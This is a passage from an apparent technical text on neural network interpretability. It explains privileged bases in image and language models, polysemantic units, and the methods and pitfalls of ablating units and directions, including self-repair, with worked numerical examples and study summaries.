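A ReLU between the two matrices breaks the symmetry. Take the activations h = (1, −1) and let R be a rotation by 45 degrees. Rotating first gives Rh = (1.41, 0), which has no negative entries for the ReLU to remove:

ReLU(Rh) = (1.41, 0)

Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives a different result:

R·ReLU(h) = (0.71, 0.71)

The next matrix can no longer compensate for the rotation. Multiplying (1.41, 0) by Rᵀ gives (1, −1) instead of the original network's (1, 0), because the ReLU did not set the −1 to zero.

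The only rotations or reflections that always commute with a ReLU are those that reorder the neurons. A ReLU does not change a vector with a 1 for one neuron and 0 everywhere else, so it must also leave the rotated vector unchanged, which means the rotated vector has no negative entries. The same is true for every neuron. The rotated vectors must also remain at right angles to one another, and vectors without negative entries can be at right angles only if they have no nonzero coordinate in common. Each rotated vector therefore has exactly one nonzero coordinate, so the rotation only reorders the neurons.

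This gives a precise test for one kind of privileged basis. An architecture privileges a basis if rotating the activations changes the function the network computes and no adjustment to the neighbouring weights can fully compensate. This is true of MLP activations but not of the residual stream. Training can also privilege a basis by favouring some axes in a space where the architecture does not distinguish between them.

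A researcher can still rotate MLP activations after the ReLU. The next matrix can undo this rotation, so the network's output stays the same. But the rotated numbers only describe the ReLU's results, because the ReLU acted on the original coordinates.

### What depends on the choice of axes

Besides distances and angles, rotation preserves the rank of a layer's activation vectors, which is the number of dimensions they span. If the vectors all lie in one plane, they still lie in one plane after rotation. A linear probe that can use any weights also works equally well after a rotation R, because rotating its weights w along with each activation vector h gives the same output, (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. But a probe that can read only ten neurons can do much better in one basis than in another.

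Other measurements depend entirely on the axes. They include how selectively a unit responds to a concept, how many units are active at once, and what happens when a researcher removes one unit. Two neurons are enough to show how misleading this can be. Suppose a linear space represents two concepts along these directions:

- a lies along (0.6, 0.8);
- b lies along (−0.8, 0.6).

The directions are at right angles and have length 1. If a is present at strength 1 and b is absent, the activations are (0.6, 0.8). The read-out for a is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the read-out for b is −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so both are correct.

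Zeroing neuron 1 changes the activations to (0, 0.8). The read-out for a falls to 0.64, and the read-out for b rises to 0.48, although b is absent from the input. Zeroing neuron 2 leaves (0.6, 0), which gives 0.36 for a and −0.48 for b. In both cases the ablation weakens the concept that is present and creates a false signal for the other. If both concepts are present at strength 1, the activations are (−0.2, 1.4), and zeroing neuron 1 raises the read-out for a from 1 to 1.12. A researcher who expected neuron 1 to support a would find that removing it strengthened a on some inputs and weakened it on others.

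In the rotated basis, whose axes are the directions a and b, each unit's activation is the strength of one concept. When a is present and b is absent, the activations are (1, 0). Zeroing the first unit removes a completely and leaves b at 0, and zeroing the second has no effect on this input. So a is distributed over two units in the neuron basis but not in the rotated basis, although both bases describe the same vectors.

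In the same example, correlation can measure how well units fit concepts. If a and b vary independently and by the same amount, neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with a, and neuron 1 has a correlation of −0.8 with b. Ignoring signs, the best single neuron for each concept scores 0.8 and the best rotated unit scores 1. Experiments on real networks compare similar scores, but researchers usually don't know the best rotation at the start. They can always compare the native basis with random rotations, and the scores should be about the same if the native axes are arbitrary.

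### Random directions in image networks

In an influential early paper, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units in image classifiers with the images that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. In both cases, the images seemed to have common themes. They concluded that there was no distinction between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. If that were right, labelling a neuron would be no more informative than labelling an arbitrary weighted sum of neurons.

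In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) considered two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer's space represent some interpretable concept, and neurons do so only because each neuron is a direction. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual and training tends to align them with neurons. A random rotation of the axes should give a new set of units with about as many interpretable ones as before if the first hypothesis is true, and fewer if the second is.

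To test this, Bau and colleagues needed a way to count interpretable units without relying on someone's impression of a few images. They assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then examined AlexNet, an image classifier whose fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. A convolutional unit looks for the same pattern at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations. For each unit, Bau and colleagues marked the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared the marked area with the area that each concept covered. The score was

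IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

which stands for "intersection over union". They called a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, and counted how many different concepts had a detector.

A random rotation of conv5 reduced that count by 80%. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer in steps, and found fewer detectors the further they rotated it from the native basis. The result contradicts the first hypothesis and fits the second. Some random directions are still interpretable, since about a fifth as many concepts had detectors after the full rotation.

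The rotated layer contains the same information as the original. If g stands for the later part of the network and Q for the rotation, a new later part g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives the same output for the rotated activations r as g gave for the original ones. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network could learn to use rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the upper layers from scratch. The accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore perform well without interpretable units, and its performance does not determine how many it has.

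The longer study also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues reached a different conclusion. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that scored highest along a rotated axis looked very consistent. But the overlap scores, which cover the whole dataset, showed that the axis tracked the concept less well than the best single unit did. A handful of top images is a poor sample because a direction is most likely to look good on those inputs.

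Network Dissection can't recognize a unit's concept if the dataset doesn't include it, and the top 0.5% of activations reveals little about what a unit does the rest of the time. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) addresses the second problem. It adapts the idea of a rotating basis to measure whether activation vectors cluster around suspected privileged axes, and it covers both negative and positive values. This shows how the vectors are arranged, but the meaning of the axes still has to be checked separately.

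How well concepts line up with neurons also depends on training, so architecture alone does not determine it. Zhou and colleagues found similar numbers of detectors in networks that started from different random weights, but clearly fewer in a network with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training. That network was slightly more accurate, at 50.5% compared with 50.0%. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns, but they did not test this explanation.

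### Axes that recur in networks and brains

Network Dissection requires a list of human concepts. Another approach tests whether the same axes appear in separate systems. If a layer's axes are arbitrary, there is no particular reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to share them, even if both arrange their inputs in the same geometry.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues applied this idea to recordings from several brain systems and to deep convolutional networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; full study published in 2026). The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks that handle the same sense. This agreement is hard to explain by the importance to humans of categories such as faces and food,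 because an artificial network has no biological interest in them.

Neuroscientists often compare systems with methods that ignore the axes, such as representational similarity analysis, which checks whether two systems place the same pairs of inputs close together or far apart. Khosla and colleagues report that axis-sensitive measures distinguish between models of the brain that score about equally well on standard measures. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) also uses an axis-sensitive measure, which breaks brain activity down into components that each capture a sparse group of neurons. By this measure, image networks clearly resemble the ventral visual pathway, which helps to identify objects, but resemble the lateral and dorsal pathways much less.

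Khosla and colleagues also found that with the privileged axes, fewer neurons need to be active, later neurons need fewer connections, and generalisation improves under biologically realistic constraints. These benefits might explain why the axes recur, but they could also be side effects of whatever produced the axes.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to test the benefit directly in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. They trained 180 small image classifiers, each with the extra goal of either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network in a particular layer. The networks that matched the axes were more accurate for every layer, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, which make some axes more useful than others.

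There are two reasons for caution. The reported comparison is between matching and avoiding, so the difference could come mostly from the harm done by forcing a network away from a good solution. The measure of matching also reflects the geometry of the whole layer as well as the tuning of single neurons, so the networks that had to avoid the reference axes may have ended up with a worse geometry too.

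### Twelve language models

Image networks apply a nonlinear function to the units in these studies, so some alignment is unsurprising. The residual stream of a language model is a harder case, because nothing in the architecture clearly favours its coordinates. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (November 2026) tested this case in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They used 12 models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers and three are versions of Mamba, which replaces attention with another mechanism. The study's "units" are residual stream coordinates, so its results are not about MLP neurons.

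The method compares a model's activations X with some target Y, such as another model's activations, on the same sentences. For each target unit, de Varda and colleagues use one set of sentences to find the single axis of X whose activations correlate most strongly with it, whether positively or negatively. They then measure the correlation of the matched pair on sentences that played no part in the matching. The score is the average over all d target units:

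score = (1/d) Σⱼ sⱼ · corr(X_m(j), Yⱼ)

Here m(j) is the axis matched to target unit j, and sⱼ is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the correlation in the first set. Several target units may have the same match, so the two systems can have different numbers of units.

De Varda and colleagues calculate the score for three versions of X:

- the native basis;
- random rotations, with intermediate steps as in Network Dissection;
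- the best rotation that they could find by gradually adjusting R to improve the score.

Any difference between these scores must come from the choice of axes. The native basis would score about the same as a random rotation if its axes were arbitrary, and as high as the best rotation if they were fully canonical, matching the target's axes as well as possible.

#### Agreement between models

The first comparison used 627 sentences and took Pythia-160M, a small transformer, as the reference. Its average alignment with the other models was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027, and was positive for all 12 pairs. One pair was two copies of Pythia-160M that started from different random weights. Their native alignment was higher, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by a similar amount. The agreement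 between axes therefore extends across model families.

This is strong evidence that an effect exists but is small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to only about 7% of a unit's variation. The high score for random rotations also needs an explanation, since a random axis should seldom match anything closely in a space with hundreds of dimensions. This is probably because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so almost any axis picks up part of this shared variation. The native axes pick up slightly more of what the other model's units track.

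#### Agreement with the brain

The second comparison replaced the other model with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The target units were voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, in the regions that respond to language. Random rotation reduced the alignment from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments.

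These correlations are tiny, but brain scans are noisy. Even in the most reliable fifth of the voxels, which de Varda and colleagues used for their main analysis, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated on average at only 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. The choice of method matters more here than elsewhere. If only positive correlations count as matches, the native basis has only a marginal advantage in the second experiment. De Varda and colleagues attribute this to an artefact in the largest GPT-2 model, where all the units in late layers share one dominant direction.

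#### Agreement with linguistic concepts

The third comparison is the most relevant to the search for features, because its targets are concepts that a person can name. Three of the tests use pairs of items in which one is well formed and the other is not:

- invented words with a correct or incorrect ending;
- grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from 12 areas of syntax;
- phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects", paired with "caterpillars, and other gems".

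The other two tests use people's ratings of 13,372 words. One set covers six senses, such as sight and taste, and the other covers three aspects of emotion, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is.

| Concept | Native score minus random score | Models with a higher native score | Score after the best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Syntax | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
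| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native basis was better than random rotations for every kind of concept, though not in every model. Within syntax, the advantage seemed larger for contrasts that involve the form of a word, such as irregular endings and agreement, than for purely structural ones. This is roughly consistent with single coordinates tending to follow simpler properties. However, the difference was statistically significant for only eight of the 12 syntactic contrasts.

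#### The distance from the best rotation

The last column of the table shows how well single axes could represent these concepts if a researcher were free to choose the axes. The best rotation beat the native basis on every target in all 12 models. The gap was large for the linguistic concepts and the other models, and smaller for the brain comparison. When de Varda and colleagues used all the language voxels, the native basis scored roughly a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one.

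Choosing a new rotation for each concept could give the rotated axes an unfair advantage, because the model has only one native basis. De Varda and colleagues therefore looked for a single rotation to serve all 16 linguistic tests. It did almost exactly as well as the separate rotations, and no score changed by more than about 0.015. One set of axes can thus fit all of these concepts much better than the native axes do.

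The 16 tests have only 23 target dimensions between them, and the layers have at least 768 axes, so the search for the best rotation needs to find only 23 suitable directions at right angles and can place the other axes almost anywhere. The resulting rotation therefore should not be taken as the model's true basis. The gap does show that these concepts are available along single directions and that most of those directions are far from any native axis. In the residual stream, no single unit captures the typical concept in these tests, although the concept's best coordinate is a little more informative than a random direction would be.

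#### Reading a concept from a few units

De Varda and colleagues also asked how many units a linear read-out needs. They trained read-outs to predict each linguistic concept from the activations, then measured the kurtosis of the weights across units, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than in random rotations.

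This could be useful to the network because computations that read from different small groups of units are less likely to interfere with one another, and an update to one is less likely to damage another. But the read-outs are the researchers' own, so they show what a later layer could do with a few units, not what the model's later layers do. De Varda and colleagues say they did not test whether sparse read-outs reduce interference. They suggest that the partial alignment may be a compromise between keeping concepts apart and fitting many concepts into a limited number of dimensions.

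That might also explain a difference from earlier work on vision. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes that Khosla and colleagues studied in image networks and sensory cortex were much closer to the best possible alignment. A language model's hidden state has to support word forms, syntax, meaning and reasoning at the same time, which may leave less room for dedicated axes. This explanation is plausible but untested. The architectures also differ, because the vision results come largely from units with a nonlinear function and the language results come from the residual stream.

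#### Growth during training

To find out when the alignment appears, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training. The two models in each pair were the same size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, but had different random starting weights and saw the training data in a different order. Before training, the average difference between native and rotated scores was 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and it had grown at all five sizes. Most of the increase came after roughly step 30,000 of 143,000.

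In the four larger sizes, the native and rotated scores both peaked within about the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered, while the gap between them slowly widened. The gap therefore did not grow simply because the models became more alike. Since it grew during training, architecture can account for little of the effect. Something in training must favour the native axes, even though rotating the space does not change the loss.

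### Adam as a source of alignment

The main suspected cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and steps the opposite way. Rotating the weights rotates the gradient, and therefore the step, in the same way. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) describe an experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameter space, trains the network, then reverses the rotation. SGD produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam, the optimiser behind most large language models, produces a different one.

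The difference comes from how Adam sets the size of each step. It keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v, separately for every weight. Leaving aside some minor corrections, it changes each weight by

−η · m / √v

where η is the learning rate. Suppose there are two weights and the first gradient is (0.6, 0.8). SGD moves along the line of (0.6, 0.8). For Adam, the first m is the gradient itself and √v is the size of each entry, so the ratio is (1, 1) and both weights change by the same amount. Now describe the same situation in a rotated basis whose first axis points along the gradient. The gradient is (1, 0), so Adam's ratio is also (1, 0), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) after rotating back. Two runs of Adam that differ only by a rotation therefore diverge at the very first step.

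Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out layer normalisation (the rescaling step before each block) and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes of the native axes' special status. They provisionally blamed Adam's separate scaling of each dimension. Caples and Neuhaus took up their suggestion to compare Adam with SGD. Caples later explained that SGD favours no direction, so it does not push features away from the axes, and that a random starting point is very unlikely to be aligned with the axes by chance. Caples therefore guessed that a privileged basis would survive a switch from Adam to SGD during training.

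*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating the whole parameter space made GPT-2 train 16% more slowly with Adam. Adam therefore benefits from the ordinary axes, but they are not the only ones that work well, since the same study found structured rotations that preserved or even improved its performance.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, a mathematical study from August 2026, considers a model whose weight matrix is a product, W = UVᵀ. Multiplying U and V by the same rotation leaves W and the loss unchanged, just as rotating the residual stream leaves a language model's loss unchanged. The study shows that gradient descent and the newer optimisers Muon and Shampoo respect this symmetry, while Adam and RMSProp do not. Training a language model entirely with Muon would therefore test whether Adam's scaling is responsible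 for the special coordinates. If it is, the model should show much weaker alignment in its residual stream.

Adam's sensitivity to the axes explains why the coordinates differ from random directions, but not why coordinates in separate models come to respond to similar things, which is what de Varda and colleagues found. They suggest that the similarity could pass to the coordinates from MLP neurons. The architecture privileges the basis of these neurons, and there are theoretical reasons to expect separate models to develop similar neurons. Adam separately scales the weights that carry each neuron's output to the residual stream. If a coordinate ends up receiving most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to much the same things as they do. Nobody has yet shown that the most strongly aligned coordinates get their input in this way.

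A privileged basis also does not guarantee that neurons will line up with the concepts in a task. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, trained small ReLU networks with gradient descent on targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. For a target that combines two directions, the networks learned the right plane almost perfectly within 200 updates, but their neurons responded to mixtures of the two directions. Another target, a sum of squares such as x₁² + x₂², depends only on the distance from the origin, so any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane describes it equally well. No axis is the "real" first concept in this case, even though the plane is well defined.

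### Privileged axes can still be polysemantic

The claim that an axis is privileged compares it with other directions. De Varda and colleagues separate two versions of this claim. One is that the axis recurs in other networks or in brains, which researchers can check without knowing what the axis represents. The other is that the axis carries more information about some named concept than a random direction does. Neither version requires the axis to represent only one concept.

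Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and represents 1,000 independent concepts of equal strength, all at right angles. A random direction will typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with any one of them. Now take a neuron whose activation is

0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c + 0.5d

where a, b, c and d are four unrelated concepts. Its correlation with each of the four is 0.5, far higher than a random direction would usually achieve. If networks trained from other starting points contained the same neuron, it would pass both tests for a privileged axis. It would also be thoroughly polysemantic, and a label for any one of the four concepts would miss three quarters of what makes it vary.

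Real networks contain such units. Zhou and colleagues describe one in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. The first may represent a broader concept, such as four-legged animals, but it is harder to find a single concept that covers the second. Network Dissection gives each unit only its highest-scoring label, so the number of detectors can fall after rotation even if many units have several meanings.

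Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence that a layer's axes are arbitrary, and a privileged basis is weak evidence that each neuron can be understood on its own. Removing a neuron can also leave most of a concept intact, even when the neuron's axis is privileged. In the case of the four-concept neuron, if only a is present, at strength 1, zeroing the neuron lowers the read-out for a to 0.75 and gives b, c and d false read-outs of −0.25 each.

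## Removing single units: what ablation can and cannot show

Zeroing the four-concept neuron left three quarters of a concept's read-out in place, so a researcher might conclude that the neuron hardly mattered. Such experiments date from the early days of connectionism and resemble the study of brain damage. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), early researchers disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, which they took as a general property of neural networks. Others disabled particular units to find out what each one did.

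### Three ways to remove a unit

Suppose the activation that scales an MLP neuron's output vector varies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and is 6 on the current input. A researcher can replace this value in several ways:

- zero ablation sets it to 0, so the layer's output loses 6 times the neuron's output vector;
- mean ablation sets it to 5, so the output loses only 1 times that vector;
- resample ablation sets it to the neuron's value on some other input, perhaps 4.

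The neuron carries information about the input only in its variation around 5. Mean ablation removes this variation but keeps the constant 5. Zero ablation removes both, so the model may get worse merely because the later weights are adapted to the missing constant.

Researchers usually infer that a unit has a role in the task if ablating it lowers performance, and that it has no role if performance stays the same. The second inference can be wrong even when the ablation works perfectly.

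### A hundred units with one signal

Suppose a layer represents "plural" with 100 units. Each adds 0.01 along the same direction, and the next layer receives the sum, which is 1. Removing one unit leaves 0.99, and removing k units leaves 1 − k/100. If performance is proportional to this sum, each removal lowers performance by 1% of its original value, and removing all 100 units reduces it to zero.

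Removing single units could also have no effect. If a later unit's response depends only on whether the sum exceeds 0.5, a researcher can remove any 49 of the units without changing that response, and the later unit switches off only when all 50 are gone. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that none of them had a role, although together they are the model's only representation of "plural".

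Now suppose that the 100 units carry 100 different signals, each essential for one of 100 equally common kinds of question. Removing one unit makes the model fail on one kind, which lowers its average accuracy by 1%. Removing all 100 makes it fail on every kind. These averages match the first case, but here each concept has its own unit. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by breaking the damage down by kind of question or by counting the dimensions along which the activations vary. In the first case there is only one such dimension, because the units all carry shares of the same signal and their activations rise and fall together.

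### Selective units in image networks

An influential early study measured average damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 images and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They scored each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

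where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then zeroed each unit, or each whole feature map in the convolutional networks, and measured the increase in loss.

More selective units were not generally more important. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying a network by focusing on them could be misleading. However, they measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

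Morcos and colleagues also removed growing numbers of units in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best were more robust than the five that generalised worst. Some of the robustness in such experiments may come from storing the same signal in several places, which can help a network keep the signal when dropout switches off random units during training. As the researchers expected, networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels tolerated losing roughly the fraction of units that dropout had removed in training, but their accuracy soon fell when more were removed.

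Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but they also measured the loss for each class. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Zeroing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes is easy to miss in overall accuracy because it lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

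For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by 10 points or more. Looking only at the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some classes will do badly by chance. But Zhou and colleagues applied the same measure to random directions and found less concentrated damage. A unit's selectivity also predicted the largest loss that removing it caused in any one class. These results support the view that many of these units are specialised, though few classes depend on just one of them. Removing the five units that most affected a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

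Later results were mixed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found units that mattered to most classes, units that mattered to only a few, and units that seemed not to matter. It also found features that several units carried redundantly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) review other follow-ups in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original findings when they removed single units, but their results from removing several units suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Dalvi and colleagues found that units selective for linguistic features mattered more than less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest removed a famous "sentiment neuron" from a text-prediction network and found little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

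Leavitt and Morcos also point out a limit of ablation that applies whatever replacement value is used. Because the network's other weights developed while the unit was present, removing the unit after training can't establish whether a network needs to learn selective units, or whether having them is an advantage. Answering those questions requires changing the training, for example by penalising selectivity. For a finished network, they propose comparing the removal of selective neurons with the removal of selective directions that don't line up with any neuron. If removing the directions harms performance more, the network relies more on distributed representations.

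### Removing a direction

To remove a direction u of length 1 from an activation vector h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In the first 100-unit example, ablating the direction u removes the whole "plural" signal, because every unit's share lies along u. This tests whether the model depends on the signal, however many units carry it, whereas removing one unit tests whether the model depends on that unit while the other 99 remain.

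*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports both tests on a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters. In each feed-forward layer, a quarter of the parameters belong to units that perform explicit logical operations. Each unit calculates two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs A·B ("A and B") and A·(1 − B) ("A and not B"). One unit in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo".

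Removing this unit's output, or flipping its B value, changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. An increase in loss of 0.001 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 0.1%. But projecting the function/content direction out of the first layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction. For a similar unit that tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that a unit's activity can be good evidence that the model is using a feature, even if no prediction depends on that unit.

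The ratios leave some doubt about what the directions carry. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space usually captures little of the layer's activity, so removing almost any very active direction would look damaging by comparison. A random direction with equally variable activations would be a stricter control. The damage from removing the function/content direction was also only 1.6 times as concentrated on function words, compared with 4.2 times for the sentence-boundary direction at its own positions. The model clearly depends on the function/content direction, but the evidence that this direction mainly carries the function/content distinction is weaker.

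Removing whole blocks of logical units showed a similar pattern. Removing the first layer's block raised the loss by 2.23 nats, while removing any single later layer's block raised it only a little. The increases from removing each layer's block separately add up to about 3.5 nats, but removing all the blocks together raised the loss by 5.16, which suggests that the layers partly substitute for one another. Removing the same number of ordinary neurons from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so this was not peculiar to the logical units.

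Projecting out one direction may not remove a concept completely. Millière and Buckner describe iterative nullspace projection, a method by Ravfogel and colleagues that repeatedly trains a linear probe for the concept on what remains and projects out the direction the probe uses. This removes only the information that linear probes can find.

Projecting out one concept's direction can also damage other concepts. In the earlier example of three concepts at 120 degrees, projecting out A's direction (1, 0) turns B's vector from (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 0.87). The read-out for B falls from 1 to 0.75, and the read-out for C moves from −0.5 to −0.75. A large drop in performance could therefore come partly from damage to B and C. Harding's test for use is meant to exclude this kind of side effect.

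### Compensation by later layers

Removing a unit or layer that contributes a lot may change the model's output only a little if later layers compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's preferred next token, which is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to that logit when everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond.

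For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal also deprives later layers of that layer's output. After the removal of one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lowered the preferred token's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't explain the effect.

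Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, on ordinary training text. They call it self-repair and calculate it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of self-repair came from the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual-stream vector by its length. Removing a head usually shortens that vector, so dividing by the smaller length amplifies everything that remains.

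Much of this apparent repair may be later layers following the same rules as before the ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 5 to a token's score and a later MLP always subtracts 40% of what the layer adds, leaving 3. If a researcher removes the attention layer, the MLP has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The smaller drop looks like compensation even though the MLP's rule hasn't changed.

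Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tested this explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), using four language models that judged statements true or false. They gradually weakened and reversed the signal in one or two important neurons and measured the contributions of later units. If a backup switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of 81 later units or directions responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. The linear fits also predicted responses at held-out intermediate strengths. However, the study covers a single task, and its later units all promote or suppress words related to truth.

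Direct opposition may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) describes removing ten attention heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Opposition from other heads fell almost to zero, as the counterweight explanation predicts, but backup heads also contributed more. Removing only the original heads' direct input to the backups did not reproduce that increase, so the removals must have affected the backups at least partly through other routes.

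Similar opposition occurs in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, these vectors partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such vectors have equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The strength of a layer's correction also depended on the previous layer's contribution, so an ablation would normally change the correction too.

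Researchers can separate a component's own contribution from later responses by holding the later components at their original values. To find backups, they can remove the main components and test which of the others become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a July 2026 study of attention heads, scored heads in this way, and the scores correlated positively with the heads' measured repair in 11 of 12 held-out tests. Neither method is complete, because freezing later components also removes effects that they would normally pass on, and testing every combination of components is impossible in a large model.

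### Values outside the normal range

An ablation can also put the model into a state that no real input produces. Suppose the neuron that varies between 4 and 6 is at 4 for true statements and 6 for false ones. Its neutral value is the midpoint, 5, and a true statement normally lowers it by 1. Setting it to zero lowers it by 5, which makes the "true" signal five times as strong as usual.

Ahmad and colleagues describe every ablation as a dose on this scale. For a pair of matching true and false statements, let m be the midpoint of the neuron's two activations and Δ the partner statement's activation minus the current one's. Replacing the current activation with v gives the dose

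λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 is neutral, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For the true statement in the example, Δ is 2 and zero ablation gives a dose of 5, which exaggerates the answer. For the false statement, Δ is −2, so the same ablation gives a dose of −5 and strongly reverses the answer.

Mean ablation isn't always neutral either. If the neuron's values for another pair are 5.4 and 5.6, their midpoint is 5.5, and setting the neuron to its overall average of 5 again gives a dose of 5 in one direction or the other. Mean ablation can also do more damage than setting the neuron to zero. Morcos and colleagues found this in their CIFAR-10 networks, perhaps because many ReLU units are often at zero anyway.

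The best replacement value comes from a closely matched input that differs only in the concept under study. This keeps the neuron within its normal range, although its combination with the other neurons' values may still be unusual. Resample ablation with unrelated inputs also uses real values, but the result depends on which input the researcher draws, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternatives.

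### Single units with large effects

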